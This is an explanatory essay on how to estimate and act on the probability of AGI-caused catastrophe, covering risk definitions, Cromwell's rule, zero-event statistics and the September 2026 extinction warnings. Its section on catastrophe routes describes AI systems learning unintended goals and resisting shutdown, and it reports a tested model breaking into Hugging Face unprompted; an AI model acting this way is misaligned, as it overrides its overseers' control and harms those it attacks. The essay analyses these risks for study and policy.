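# Risk from AGI as a probability greater than zero: estimating it under deep uncertainty and deciding when to act

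## The question and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of their researchers believe that AGI, or the more capable systems they expect after it, could kill much or all of humanity. Other informed people think the chance is tiny, or that nobody can say what it is. People therefore argue about how likely this unprecedented event is, and about what governments and companies should do while that remains in dispute.

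In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The risk became front-page news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend), replied within a day. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he personally put the chance at ">10% within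 the next decade".

That was his own figure, not his employer's. He added that current models pose a low risk and that he worries about superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) arising from systems that improve themselves, as IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reported. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within ten years. This is a much weaker claim than Hubinger's, since even a one-in-a-billion chance is non-zero. Politicians of both American parties called for new rules, but President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

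### Two responses

One common response is that any real chance of human extinction demands action. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (a thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion). The 0.1% is a supposition, and the eight million depends on it. Gowers says he does not know how worried to be, and he treats that ignorance, given the stakes, as a reason for more people to study the matter.

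In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) try to justify action without estimating a probability. They argue that the precautionary principle applies when a harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, and they take the principle to mean evaluating grave risks carefully before taking them. But a few lines later they cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance, so their argument does rely on probability estimates. It also leaves open how much caution is enough and how much we may have to give up for it.

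The opposite response is that a risk nobody can measure requires no action. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, makes a related but more careful argument. It notes that an insurer can base a driver's risk on past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to base an estimate on. It also argues that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. This matters even more when the burden falls unevenly, as it would if the government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly. The essay objects only to using these forecasts in public policy, and it does not conclude that governments should do nothing. A Washington Post editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, came closer to that conclusion. It said that people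 inside the AI companies have no "special knowledge" of machines that do not exist yet, and that the moment calls for "humility and patience".

Both responses are too simple when taken as slogans. Governments cannot act on every non-zero chance, and the essay notes that they spend little effort on alien invasion. But a risk that cannot be measured may still deserve attention. The computer scientist Hussein Abbass called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" and urged governments to regulate in the same interview, according to Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable, and that people should obviously be cautious, as reported in IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence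 Could Kill Humans*. Both men's positions are consistent because people can have good reason to take precautions without knowing the odds, as when someone smells gas and leaves the house.

### How AGI could cause a catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues use "AGI" for AI with intelligence comparable to that of humans and "artificial superintelligence" for AI that exceeds human intelligence. Much of the danger they describe comes from AI systems being agents, meaning that they plan and act towards a goal without a person directing each step.

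People who fear a catastrophe from AGI usually have one of two routes in mind. In the first, people misuse the technology, for instance by using a capable model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. In the second, people lose control of it. The argument for this second route has several steps, and sceptics dispute each of them. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so the goal they give a system may have a loophole, or the system may learn a goal that fits their wishes in training but departs from them later. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has resources, so even a harmless-sounding goal can give it reason to resist a shutdown. If that system were also better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, people might be unable to stop it.

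The routes differ in timing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that an out-of-control AI could spread new pathogens or hack early-warning systems to provoke a nuclear war. In the same interview, carried by Gulf News, he said that these fears do not concern current systems and that human misuse is the higher risk over the next year or two. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios. But in July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, which is some evidence on the other side. The incident is strong evidence that agents take harmful actions nobody asked for, but it helps much less in estimating the probability that such actions will kill everyone.

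### Belief, chance and ignorance

"Probability" can mean two things. A *frequency* is how often something happens in repeated trials, such as the share of a city's drivers who make an insurance claim each year. A *credence* is a degree of belief, such as a woman's 70% confidence that she left her umbrella on the train. The umbrella is either there or it isn't, and her 70% doesn't come from repeated trials. Hubinger's figure is a credence, as is anyone's "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Credences can be based on frequencies, as a weather forecaster's usually are. But there is no record of past catastrophes caused by AGI, so a credence about one needs some other basis.

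Uncertainty also has different origins. Before a coin toss, the uncertainty is *aleatory*, meaning it comes from chance in the process. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. A sensible person's credence in heads is 50% both times, but she can improve on it by looking only in the second case. Much of the uncertainty about AGI is epistemic. For example, whether a given training method produces a system that resists shutdown is a fact about the method that research could in principle uncover. Some of the uncertainty is closer to aleatory, such as which company builds AGI first or who holds office when it does.

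The economist Frank Knight drew a further distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He kept the word "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. A fire insurer with decades of claims faces risk; someone opening the first restaurant of its kind in a town faces uncertainty. Knight wanted to explain profit. A business can insure against odds that everyone knows, or add them to its costs, so he reasoned that lasting profit must reward people who bear what nobody can measure. (Engineers and regulators use "risk" more widely than Knight did, for the scenarios that could go wrong with the probability and severity of each, measured or not.)

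*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that p(doom) presents what Knight would call an uncertainty as though it were a risk, behind "a facade of quantification". The natural reply is that people still have to choose, even if they decline to give a number. The restaurant owner can't measure her prospects, but she still has to decide whether to sign the lease. If she signs, she has treated success as likely enough to justify the rent. People disagree about whether she then has a probability or only behaves as if she had one.

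*Deep uncertainty* is the state in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how much the outcomes are worth. Parents choosing a school to prepare their child for the jobs of 2045 face a small version of this, because they don't know what those jobs will be and may not agree on what would count as a good life for the child. With AGI, researchers disagree about whether the loss-of-control story describes real systems, how probable the outcomes are, and how to weigh a delay in new medicines against a danger to people not yet born.

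*Expected value* is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning $200 has an expected value of $2. When the outcomes are harms, the same sum gives an expected loss. Because expected value is an average, it can be very different from anything that will actually happen. Gowers supposes that the mathematicians' work has 999 chances in 1,000 of changing nothing and one chance in 1,000 of saving everybody. Under expected-value reasoning, that gamble is worth the same as rescuing eight million people for certain, although neither outcome saves that number. Many people who accept the method for raffle tickets hesitate to apply it here.

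### Which outcome, and by when

An estimate of the risk from AGI needs to specify the event whose probability is being estimated. A *catastrophe* is a very large loss of life or social order. *Extinction* is the death of all humans. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a billion people and then ended would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. If machines or a few people held power forever and everyone else was alive but powerless, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

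The warnings of September 2026 covered several of these outcomes, so they should not be compared as estimates of a single quantity. Hubinger wrote about the death of all humans. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad. Permanent loss of control is one candidate. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which could happen without people dying. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, in a sentence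 that gives no date. Yoshua Bengio described a milder outcome. He told AFP that the destruction of humanity was an extreme and that an AI which shut down a banking system would still be "very, very serious", according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*.

Hubinger's figure shows how much a risk estimate depends on its wording. He said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade", although the article itself has the period right. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then restated the claim as "by 2030", as did The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to a little over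 4% by the end of 2030, so the error more than doubles the risk claimed for that period. The distortion is probably larger, because Hubinger thinks today's models are low-risk and fears systems that do not exist yet, which would put more of his 10% in the later years.

Changing the outcome matters as much. In one older study, forecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction by then, The Irish Times reports. The first estimate is more than five times the second. To be consistent, it had to be at least as high, because extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity. For the same reason, the probability for a longer period can't be lower than for a shorter period within it, so anyone who puts extinction at 5% by 2050 must put it at 5% or more by 2100.

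For the same outcome, Hubinger's estimate of 10% is about 26 times the forecasters' 0.38%. This ratio understates their disagreement because his estimate covers ten years, while theirs covers the rest of the century.

A gap of that size raises three questions. How likely is a specified outcome by a specified date? How sure can anyone be of the answer? And what should people do, given both? Hubinger and the forecasters disagree about the first. The writers who call such probabilities too unreliable for policy are raising the second, and an honest reply to them might be a range, or an admission that the evidence does not support one. The third question remains either way, because companies keep building the systems and governments either restrain them or leave them alone.

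## What "risk" means and what "greater than zero" adds

Risk analysts have never agreed on what "risk" means. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it appointed a committee to define the word. Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the committee worked for four years and then gave up, suggesting that authors choose their own definitions and explain them clearly.

The simplest definition of risk is expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, uses this as its main definition. Suppose a dike has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year and would drown 500 people if it did. Its expected loss is five deaths a year. An engineer can compare that with another dike's expected loss, or with the cost of a higher wall.

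Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed something larger. Somebody who asks "what is the risk?", they argued, is really asking three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario therefore gets a triplet of answers, written (*s*, *p*, *x*) for scenario, probability and consequence. The risk is the whole list of triplets:

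*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …}

They used "hazard" for a source of danger, however likely it is to cause harm. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a safeguard. An AI model that could help someone design a pathogen is also a hazard, and the risk from it depends on who can use it, what else they would need and who might stop them.

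Kaplan and Garrick wrote this relation as hazard divided by safeguards and concluded that "Risk is never zero, but it can be small." Increasing the safeguards makes the fraction smaller, but never zero. The fraction is only an illustration, since nobody measures safeguards in units. It also covers only people who take on the hazard. Somebody who stays at home cannot drown on the crossing, although staying at home has other dangers.

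### Probability and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the phrase "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability *and* consequence". Suppose one activity has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 10 people, and another has a 1 in a billion chance each year of killing a billion. Multiplying probability by consequence gives one expected death a year for both, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk.

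People can learn from the smaller accidents. After thirty years the first activity will probably have had about three. If it has had ten, its owners know that 1 in 10 was too low, and investigators have had ten accidents to study. The second activity will almost certainly run for thirty years without incident, even if the real chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, which would raise the expected loss from one death a year to 100,000. Nobody could tell from the safety record which chance was right, so an error in the estimate, or in the model behind it, could go unnoticed until the disaster happened. A town can also recover from ten deaths, whereas the disaster would kill about an eighth of everyone alive.

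Someone who ranks options by expected loss can accept all of this, because her rule is for choosing between risks and Kaplan and Garrick were describing what a risk is. They also gave the formula for reducing a risk to one number, but warned that this discards a great deal of information.

Kaplan and Garrick represent a risk as a curve. For example, a chemical plant might have one of three accidents in its lifetime: a 5% chance of one that kills 10 people, a 3% chance of one that kills 100, and a 1% chance of one that kills 1,000. Adding up the probabilities, starting with the worst accident, gives a 1% chance of at least 1,000 deaths, a 4% chance of at least 100, and a 9% chance of at least 10. Plotted with deaths along the bottom and probability up the side, these points make a staircase that descends to the right. Each accident really stands for a family of accidents of slightly different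 sizes, so Kaplan and Garrick smoothed the staircase into a curve. The height of the curve's left end is the probability of any damage, and its right end marks the worst damage possible.

For deaths from AGI, the right end of the curve is the whole human population. People who disagree about the risk of extinction disagree about the curve's height there, but may agree about the rest of it. Two curves can also cross. Suppose one way of deploying AI systems would cause many small accidents and very few large ones, while another would do the reverse. Nobody can say which is riskier without deciding how to weigh a large accident against many small ones.

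Kaplan and Garrick thought that even a single curve was not enough when analysts were unsure of it. They imagined running the activity many times and counting how often each scenario occurred. Nobody has done this, so analysts don't know the frequency, but they can say how probable they find each possible value. This produces a family of curves. An analyst can read from them, for instance, that she is 90% confident that accidents with at least 1,000 deaths would happen no more than once in 50 trials.

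Aven's *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* defines risk as the possible events and their consequences, together with the uncertainty about them. Probability is not part of the definition because it is only one tool for describing that uncertainty. A driver faces a risk whether or not anyone has put a number on it. The definition also has to include the severity of the consequences. A country's road deaths vary little from year to year, so equating risk with uncertainty alone would mean calling the roads safe even when thousands of people die on them.

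Aven worries mainly that a probability can conceal how little its author knows. Engineers may give a low probability of deaths on an offshore platform because they assume that the structure can bear a certain load. If it fails at a lower load, their probability was misleading, and nobody could have spotted the faulty assumption from the number alone. The engineers could add a probability for the strength of the structure, but that would rest on further assumptions. So Aven wants analysts to report their probabilities together with the knowledge behind them.

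Suppose two people each put the chance of catastrophe from AGI at 1%, one after years of experiments on how AI systems behave and the other because 1% felt low enough. Their basic triplets would be identical. Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves would distinguish them if both were honest about their doubts, because the second person's curves would be spread much more widely. But an assumption that nobody has noticed does not widen anyone's curves, so Aven's complaint still holds in that case. The definition also lets people like Hussein Abbass, who reject the percentages but still want regulation, say that AGI poses a risk without saying how probable the harm is. That claim is not very informative, though, because almost every activity has some uncertain bad outcome.

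### Scenarios nobody has thought of

The *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents, drew a criticism that applies to any list of scenarios. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased it, the analysts' list is finite while the real list is infinite, so the critic worries about the accidents left out. Kaplan and Garrick thought this was a fair point, and they proposed adding a line called "other" for every scenario the analysts had not thought of. This turns the vague worry into the definite question of what probability to give "other".

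Analysts always have one piece of evidence about unlisted accidents, which is that none has happened yet. If one had, they would have listed it. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record. Suppose the world has 500 reactor-years of experience without an unlisted accident. If such accidents happened once every 10 reactor-years on average, a clean record that long would be practically impossible. If they happened once every 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of a clean record would be about 95%. The record is therefore strong evidence against frequent unlisted accidents but almost no evidence against rare ones.

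Nobody has run an AGI, so the absence of surprises from one is not evidence, and the probability of "other" stays where the analyst first set it. Years of experience with present systems count only to the extent that AGI will resemble them, which is disputed.

Much of the risk may also belong in the "other" line. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't list the moves by which she will lose, but she would be foolish to conclude that she is unlikely to lose. People who fear losing control of superintelligent systems likewise don't expect to foresee the plans of something that plans better than they do. The comparison shows that the lack of a detailed scenario doesn't prove safety. It doesn't help establish whether an AI system would work against us, and sceptics can answer that nobody has shown this, whereas the grandmaster is certainly trying to win.

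Kaplan and Garrick rejected the further conclusion that nobody should build reactors. The list of scenarios for any alternative is also incomplete, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer one option over another.

### Severity without a common scale

A risk curve has a measure of damage along its horizontal axis. Kaplan and Garrick knew that one measure is often not enough, so they allowed the *x* in each triplet to have several components, such as lives and property. For a proposed rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, they printed a table with the number of people exposed down the side and the radiation dose along the top. Each cell gave the probability that at least that many people would receive at least that dose.

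People and doses can at least both be counted, but the worst outcomes feared from AI differ in kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats existential catastrophe as three endpoints. The first is human extinction. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but can never regain any real influence over where civilisation is going. The endpoints can overlap, but they concern, respectively, biological survival, the capacities of civilisation and human agency, and Sienicki and Sienicki see no reason why these should share a scale.

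Ranking disasters by deaths would put some in the wrong order, because people may recover from a disaster that kills most of humanity and never recover from a takeover that kills nobody. Permanence is also hard to establish. Fifty years after a collapse, a society that will recover two centuries later may look just like one that never will. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that calling a collapse irreversible requires explaining why society could not recover, and that a long disruption is not enough to show this.

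All this makes an expected loss hard to calculate, because somebody has to decide how bad disempowerment is compared with extinction. If disempowerment is half as bad, a 10% chance of it adds as much to the expected loss as a 5% chance of extinction. If it is a hundredth as bad, the same 10% chance adds only as much as a 0.1% chance of extinction. Two analysts could therefore agree on every probability and still differ by a factor of fifty on this part of the total. No experiment would settle their disagreement, because it is about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. How bad extinction would be also depends on values, since some people would regard it as less than a total loss if our descendants or other successors carried on what we valued.

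The analysts can postpone the problem by giving a separate probability for each endpoint, but only until someone has to make a decision. For example, a world government strong enough to stop anyone from building AGI might lower the chance of extinction but raise the chance that a few people hold power permanently. Anyone voting on such a government has to weigh those two outcomes against each other.

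### The action and the baseline

"The risk of AI" is ambiguous because it could refer to the risk of training a particular model, releasing it to the public, or letting several companies race to build AGI with today's safeguards, and these risks differ. For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis tries to foresee what will happen if people take a certain course of action, or take none. Kaplan later advised analysts to begin with a clear description of the "as-planned" scenario and define the other scenarios as departures from it. This is easy enough for a mission to Mars, but people disagree about what the plan for AGI should be. If AI systems ran the economy well and people did as they pleased, one person might call it success and another might call it disempowerment.

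The description of a risk also has to include the safeguards. A model that anyone can download poses a different risk from the same model behind a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, with staff who watch for misuse. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards *inherent* and the risk that remains after them *residual*. A sceptic talking about residual risk and a critic talking about inherent risk can seem to disagree when they are only describing different risks.

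AI companies often report a *marginal* risk, which is the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some baseline case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how this works for misuse. The analysts first estimate each step of a scenario as it would go without a language model, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice. Then they estimate how much the model changes each step. If a criminal group would have a 1% chance of success without the model and a 1.5% chance with it, the marginal risk is half a percentage point. The method applies differently to loss of control, which has no such baseline because nobody can lose control of an AI system in a world without AI systems.

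*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies don't all choose the same baseline. Some researchers compare a model with what people could find through an internet search, and others compare it with models already on the market. Comparing each model with earlier ones can hide growing risk. If every new model adds 10% to the risk posed by the previous one, each company can truthfully report a small increase, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against such comparisons for the same reason, particularly where a company compares one openly downloadable model with its last. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI, would reveal the growth.

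### Cromwell's rule

Risk depends on what people know as well as on what they do. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who found that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Before he knew about the snake, he would have said that reaching in for his letters carried no risk, but anyone who knew about it would have disagreed. The probabilities in a list of scenarios are therefore credences, which change as people learn.

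Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for changing them. It gives a person's new credence in a hypothesis *H* after she sees evidence *E*:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) ÷ P(*E*)

To update by Bayes' rule, a person multiplies her old credence in a hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. If her old credence was zero, her new credence is zero whatever the evidence was.

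Suppose Ben thinks there is a one in a million chance that a coin has heads on both sides, and Clara thinks there is no chance. They watch it land heads 20 times in a row. A two-headed coin was certain to do this, and a fair coin had about a one in a million chance of doing it, so Ben's credence that the coin is two-headed rises to about 51%. After ten more heads it passes 99.9%. Clara's credence stays at zero no matter how many heads they see.

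The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name *Cromwell's rule* to the principle that nobody should assign a probability of zero or one to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley recommended giving a tiny probability even to the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise you wouldn't change your mind if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

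Philosophers call a close relative of this rule *Regularity*. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it as the requirement that anyone with a credence in a logically consistent proposition ought to make it greater than zero. Kemeny and Shimony each defended the principle in 1955 with an argument about betting. If Clara is certain that aliens will not land next year, she should think it fair to accept a bet that pays her nothing if they stay away and costs her a thousand pounds if they land. She can't win this bet and she might lose it. It is debatable whether that makes her irrational, since she isn't sure to lose.

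Regularity also has counterexamples. Suppose somebody thinks that a coin's chance of landing heads could be any number between 0 and 1, and spreads her credence evenly over that range. Her credence that the chance is *exactly* 0.5 is zero, because that is one point among infinitely many. Yet the coin might be fair, and her reasoning seems sound. Some philosophers reply that her credence should be an infinitesimal, above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Others give up Regularity and ask only that she consider a fair coin more probable than a contradiction. Bayes' theorem can also produce zeros. Once she has seen the coin land heads and is certain of it, her credence that it landed tails on that toss is zero.

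Anyone who wants to be able to learn from future evidence should give an AI catastrophe some positive probability. It is neither one exact point on a continuous scale nor an event that observation has already ruled out, the two cases where a probability of zero can make sense.

Cromwell's rule keeps people open-minded by having them give every contingent event a probability above zero and below one, whether or not there is any evidence for it. It applies to an alien invasion or a moon made of cheese as much as to a catastrophe from AGI, and anyone who is certain that AGI will kill everybody breaks it as much as someone who is certain that it won't. Researchers who acknowledge a "non-zero chance" that AI will kill off humanity probably mean more than that it is possible, since in ordinary speech people who mention that a chance isn't zero usually think it is big enough to worry about. If that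 is what these researchers mean, they should give some idea of how big they think the chance is.

### The argument from a non-zero chance

The simple argument for acting on the risk from AGI goes like this:

1. The chance that AGI will cause human extinction is greater than zero.
2. Human extinction would be an immense loss.
3. Therefore we must act to prevent it.

The first premise is true, for the reason just given. The second is hard to deny, even if people disagree about how to measure the loss. But the conclusion follows only if *any* chance of an immense loss, however small, obliges us to act, a premise that people who use the argument tend to leave unstated. By Cromwell's rule, every imaginable disaster has some chance of happening, so anyone who accepted this premise would have to prepare for all of them. A stranger could also control anyone who accepted it by threatening a large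 enough loss, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

To repair the argument, its defender needs to say how large the probability is. In a world of eight billion people, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion, 8,000 if it is one in a million, and 80 million if it is 1%. "Greater than zero" covers all three, but even people who refuse to calculate expected losses would hardly respond to them in the same way.

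She also needs an action that would lower the probability, because a large risk doesn't by itself show that a given policy would reduce it. An alien invasion is improbable, and nobody knows how to make one less likely. Both are good reasons to spend little on preventing it. There are many proposals for reducing the risk from AGI, but their effects are uncertain. If a country banned large training runs, the ban might lower the risk, change nothing because the companies moved abroad, or make things worse because less careful developers took the lead.

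Acting also carries risks. Delaying AGI might delay medicines that would have saved many people, and a ban might require a government with dangerous powers. Humanity might even face a pandemic one day that only advanced AI could have stopped. The chance of this is greater than zero and the loss would be immense, so by the simple argument we must not delay AGI. Since the same argument supports both a ban and its opposite, it gives us no reason to prefer either.

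Kaplan and Garrick wrote that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts one only for the benefits that come with it. She has to compare the costs, benefits and risks of her options. A small risk can be unacceptable if she could remove it cheaply, and a much larger one can be acceptable if it brings a large enough benefit. They added that money spent on making one thing safer might save more lives if it went to road safety or clean drinking water.

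A better version of the argument would therefore run as follows:

1. If we carry on as we are, the probability of a specified catastrophe by a specified date is about *p*.
2. A particular action would lower that probability by a certain amount.
3. The action's costs, including the new risks it creates, are smaller than the value of that reduction.
4. Therefore we should take the action.

Suppose an action would cut the probability of extinction by one in a million but would also delay a medicine, causing 50,000 deaths. Counting only people alive today, the cut saves 8,000 expected lives, so by expected value the action is a mistake. If the cut were one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 expected lives and the action would be well worth taking. Dividing the 50,000 deaths by the number of people alive gives the break-even cut in probability. People who distrust expected value would need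 another way to support the third premise, but they would still need to know something about the action's benefits and harms.

How much they need to know depends on the action. Timothy Gowers wanted more people to study the risk. That would take few resources and could hardly make extinction more likely, so a rough belief that the danger is more than negligible may be enough to justify it. A worldwide halt to AI development would require far greater sacrifices, so its supporters need a stronger case that the danger is large and that a halt would reduce it.

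## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

The better version of the argument needs a value for *p*, the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Doctors face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds. After six months, none of the 100 patients treated this way has had a cardiac arrest or come to any other harm. The observed frequency of harm is 0 in 100, but the hospital would be rash to tell the next patient that the risk is zero.

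### What a clean record shows

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave one way of getting a probability out of such a record. As Laplace explained in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in English translation), someone who doesn't know the probability of an event can begin by supposing that it might be anything from zero to one. She spreads her credence evenly over those values and updates it by Bayes' theorem. If the risk to each patient were 10%, the chance of 100 unharmed patients in a row would be about 1 in 38,000, so the record almost rules that value out. If the risk were 1%, the chance of the same record would be 37%, so that value survives. Averaging all the possible values, each weighted by how well it fits a record of *n* trials without the event, gives

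∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. For the hospital it gives 1/102, or about 1%. An easy way to remember it is to add two imaginary patients to the record, one harmed and one unharmed, and then take the fraction harmed.

Surgeons more often use the *rule of three*, which gives an upper limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for interpreting reports of operations without complications. If *n* patients have come through unharmed, and *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*. For the hospital's 100 patients, that is 3%. If the true risk were 3%, a run of 100 unharmed patients would happen slightly less than 5% of the time, so a higher risk would mean that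 the hospital had been unusually lucky. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact limit, which is the value π for which (1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, or 2.95% for 100 patients. The rule uses three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

The 1% is an estimate of the risk and the 3% is an upper limit, and confusing them can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a surgeon can choose between an old operation that harms 2% of patients and a new one that has harmed none of its first 100. If she treats 3% as the risk of the new operation, she will stick with the old one, although her best estimate for the new one may be only 1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper limits meant to be conservative can backfire in this way. They also point out that different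 ways of representing ignorance can give conflicting answers. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, puts more credence near zero and one than Laplace did, which lowers the hospital's estimate from 1% to 0.5%.

The value of a record also depends on how well people watched for the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find no adverse events to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for them. If the hospital followed its patients for only two days, its record contains no information about heart attacks in the third week.

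### Changing the coin

Both rules assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same unknown probability. If we change the coin at each throw, Laplace wrote, "the past can shed no light upon the future". These assumptions are roughly true of 100 similar patients but much less true of AI systems. Suppose companies have released 100 AI models and none has caused a catastrophe. The rules would again give 1% and 3% for the next release, but the next model may be able to do things that none of the others could.

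That goes a little too far for AI, because successive models do have something in common. How much we can learn from their record depends on how the danger grows with capability. A drug company that gives 100 volunteers a one-milligram dose without harm has learned something about the safety of two milligrams but very little about a hundred. If AI becomes dangerous only above a level of capability that no system has reached, the record of all 100 models gives us no evidence about systems above that level. The 1% estimate can also err in the other direction, and is far too high if no AI system could ever kill everyone. Laplace made a similar point about the sunrise. His rule, applied to five thousand years of sunrises, gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds were incomparably better for anyone who understood why it rises.

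The estimate also depends on what we count as a trial. By Laplace's rule, after *n* trials without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Suppose companies released 50 models in the past ten years without a catastrophe and will release another 50 next year. If a trial is a year, the chance of a catastrophe next year is 1/12, or about 8%. If a trial is a release, the chance is 50/101, or about 50%. Both estimates use the same record, and neither definition of a trial is obviously wrong.

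Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used Laplace's rule to estimate when AGI would arrive. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Researchers had tried to build it for 64 years without success, so the rule gave a 20% chance that they would succeed by 2036. But in 1956, when the field began, the same rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years if each year counted as one trial, 83% with two-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but Laplace's rule doesn't take this into account because it starts from total ignorance.

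For a catastrophe caused by AGI, we are still in the position of 1956, with no trials to count. Laplace's rule would therefore give a 50% chance of catastrophe in AGI's first year and 91% in its first ten years, or 99% in ten years if we counted in months. The rule of three would give no upper limit, because it would require dividing by zero. These numbers are not credible, because they come from the rule and not from any evidence about AI.

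Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a more sensible chance of success on the first trial. In the version he preferred, a first-trial chance of 1/*N* falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. He favoured 1/300 for the first year of AI research, which falls to 1/364 after 64 years and gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by researchers' working time raised this to 8%, and counting them by computing power raised it to 15%. His overall estimate in 2021 was about 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

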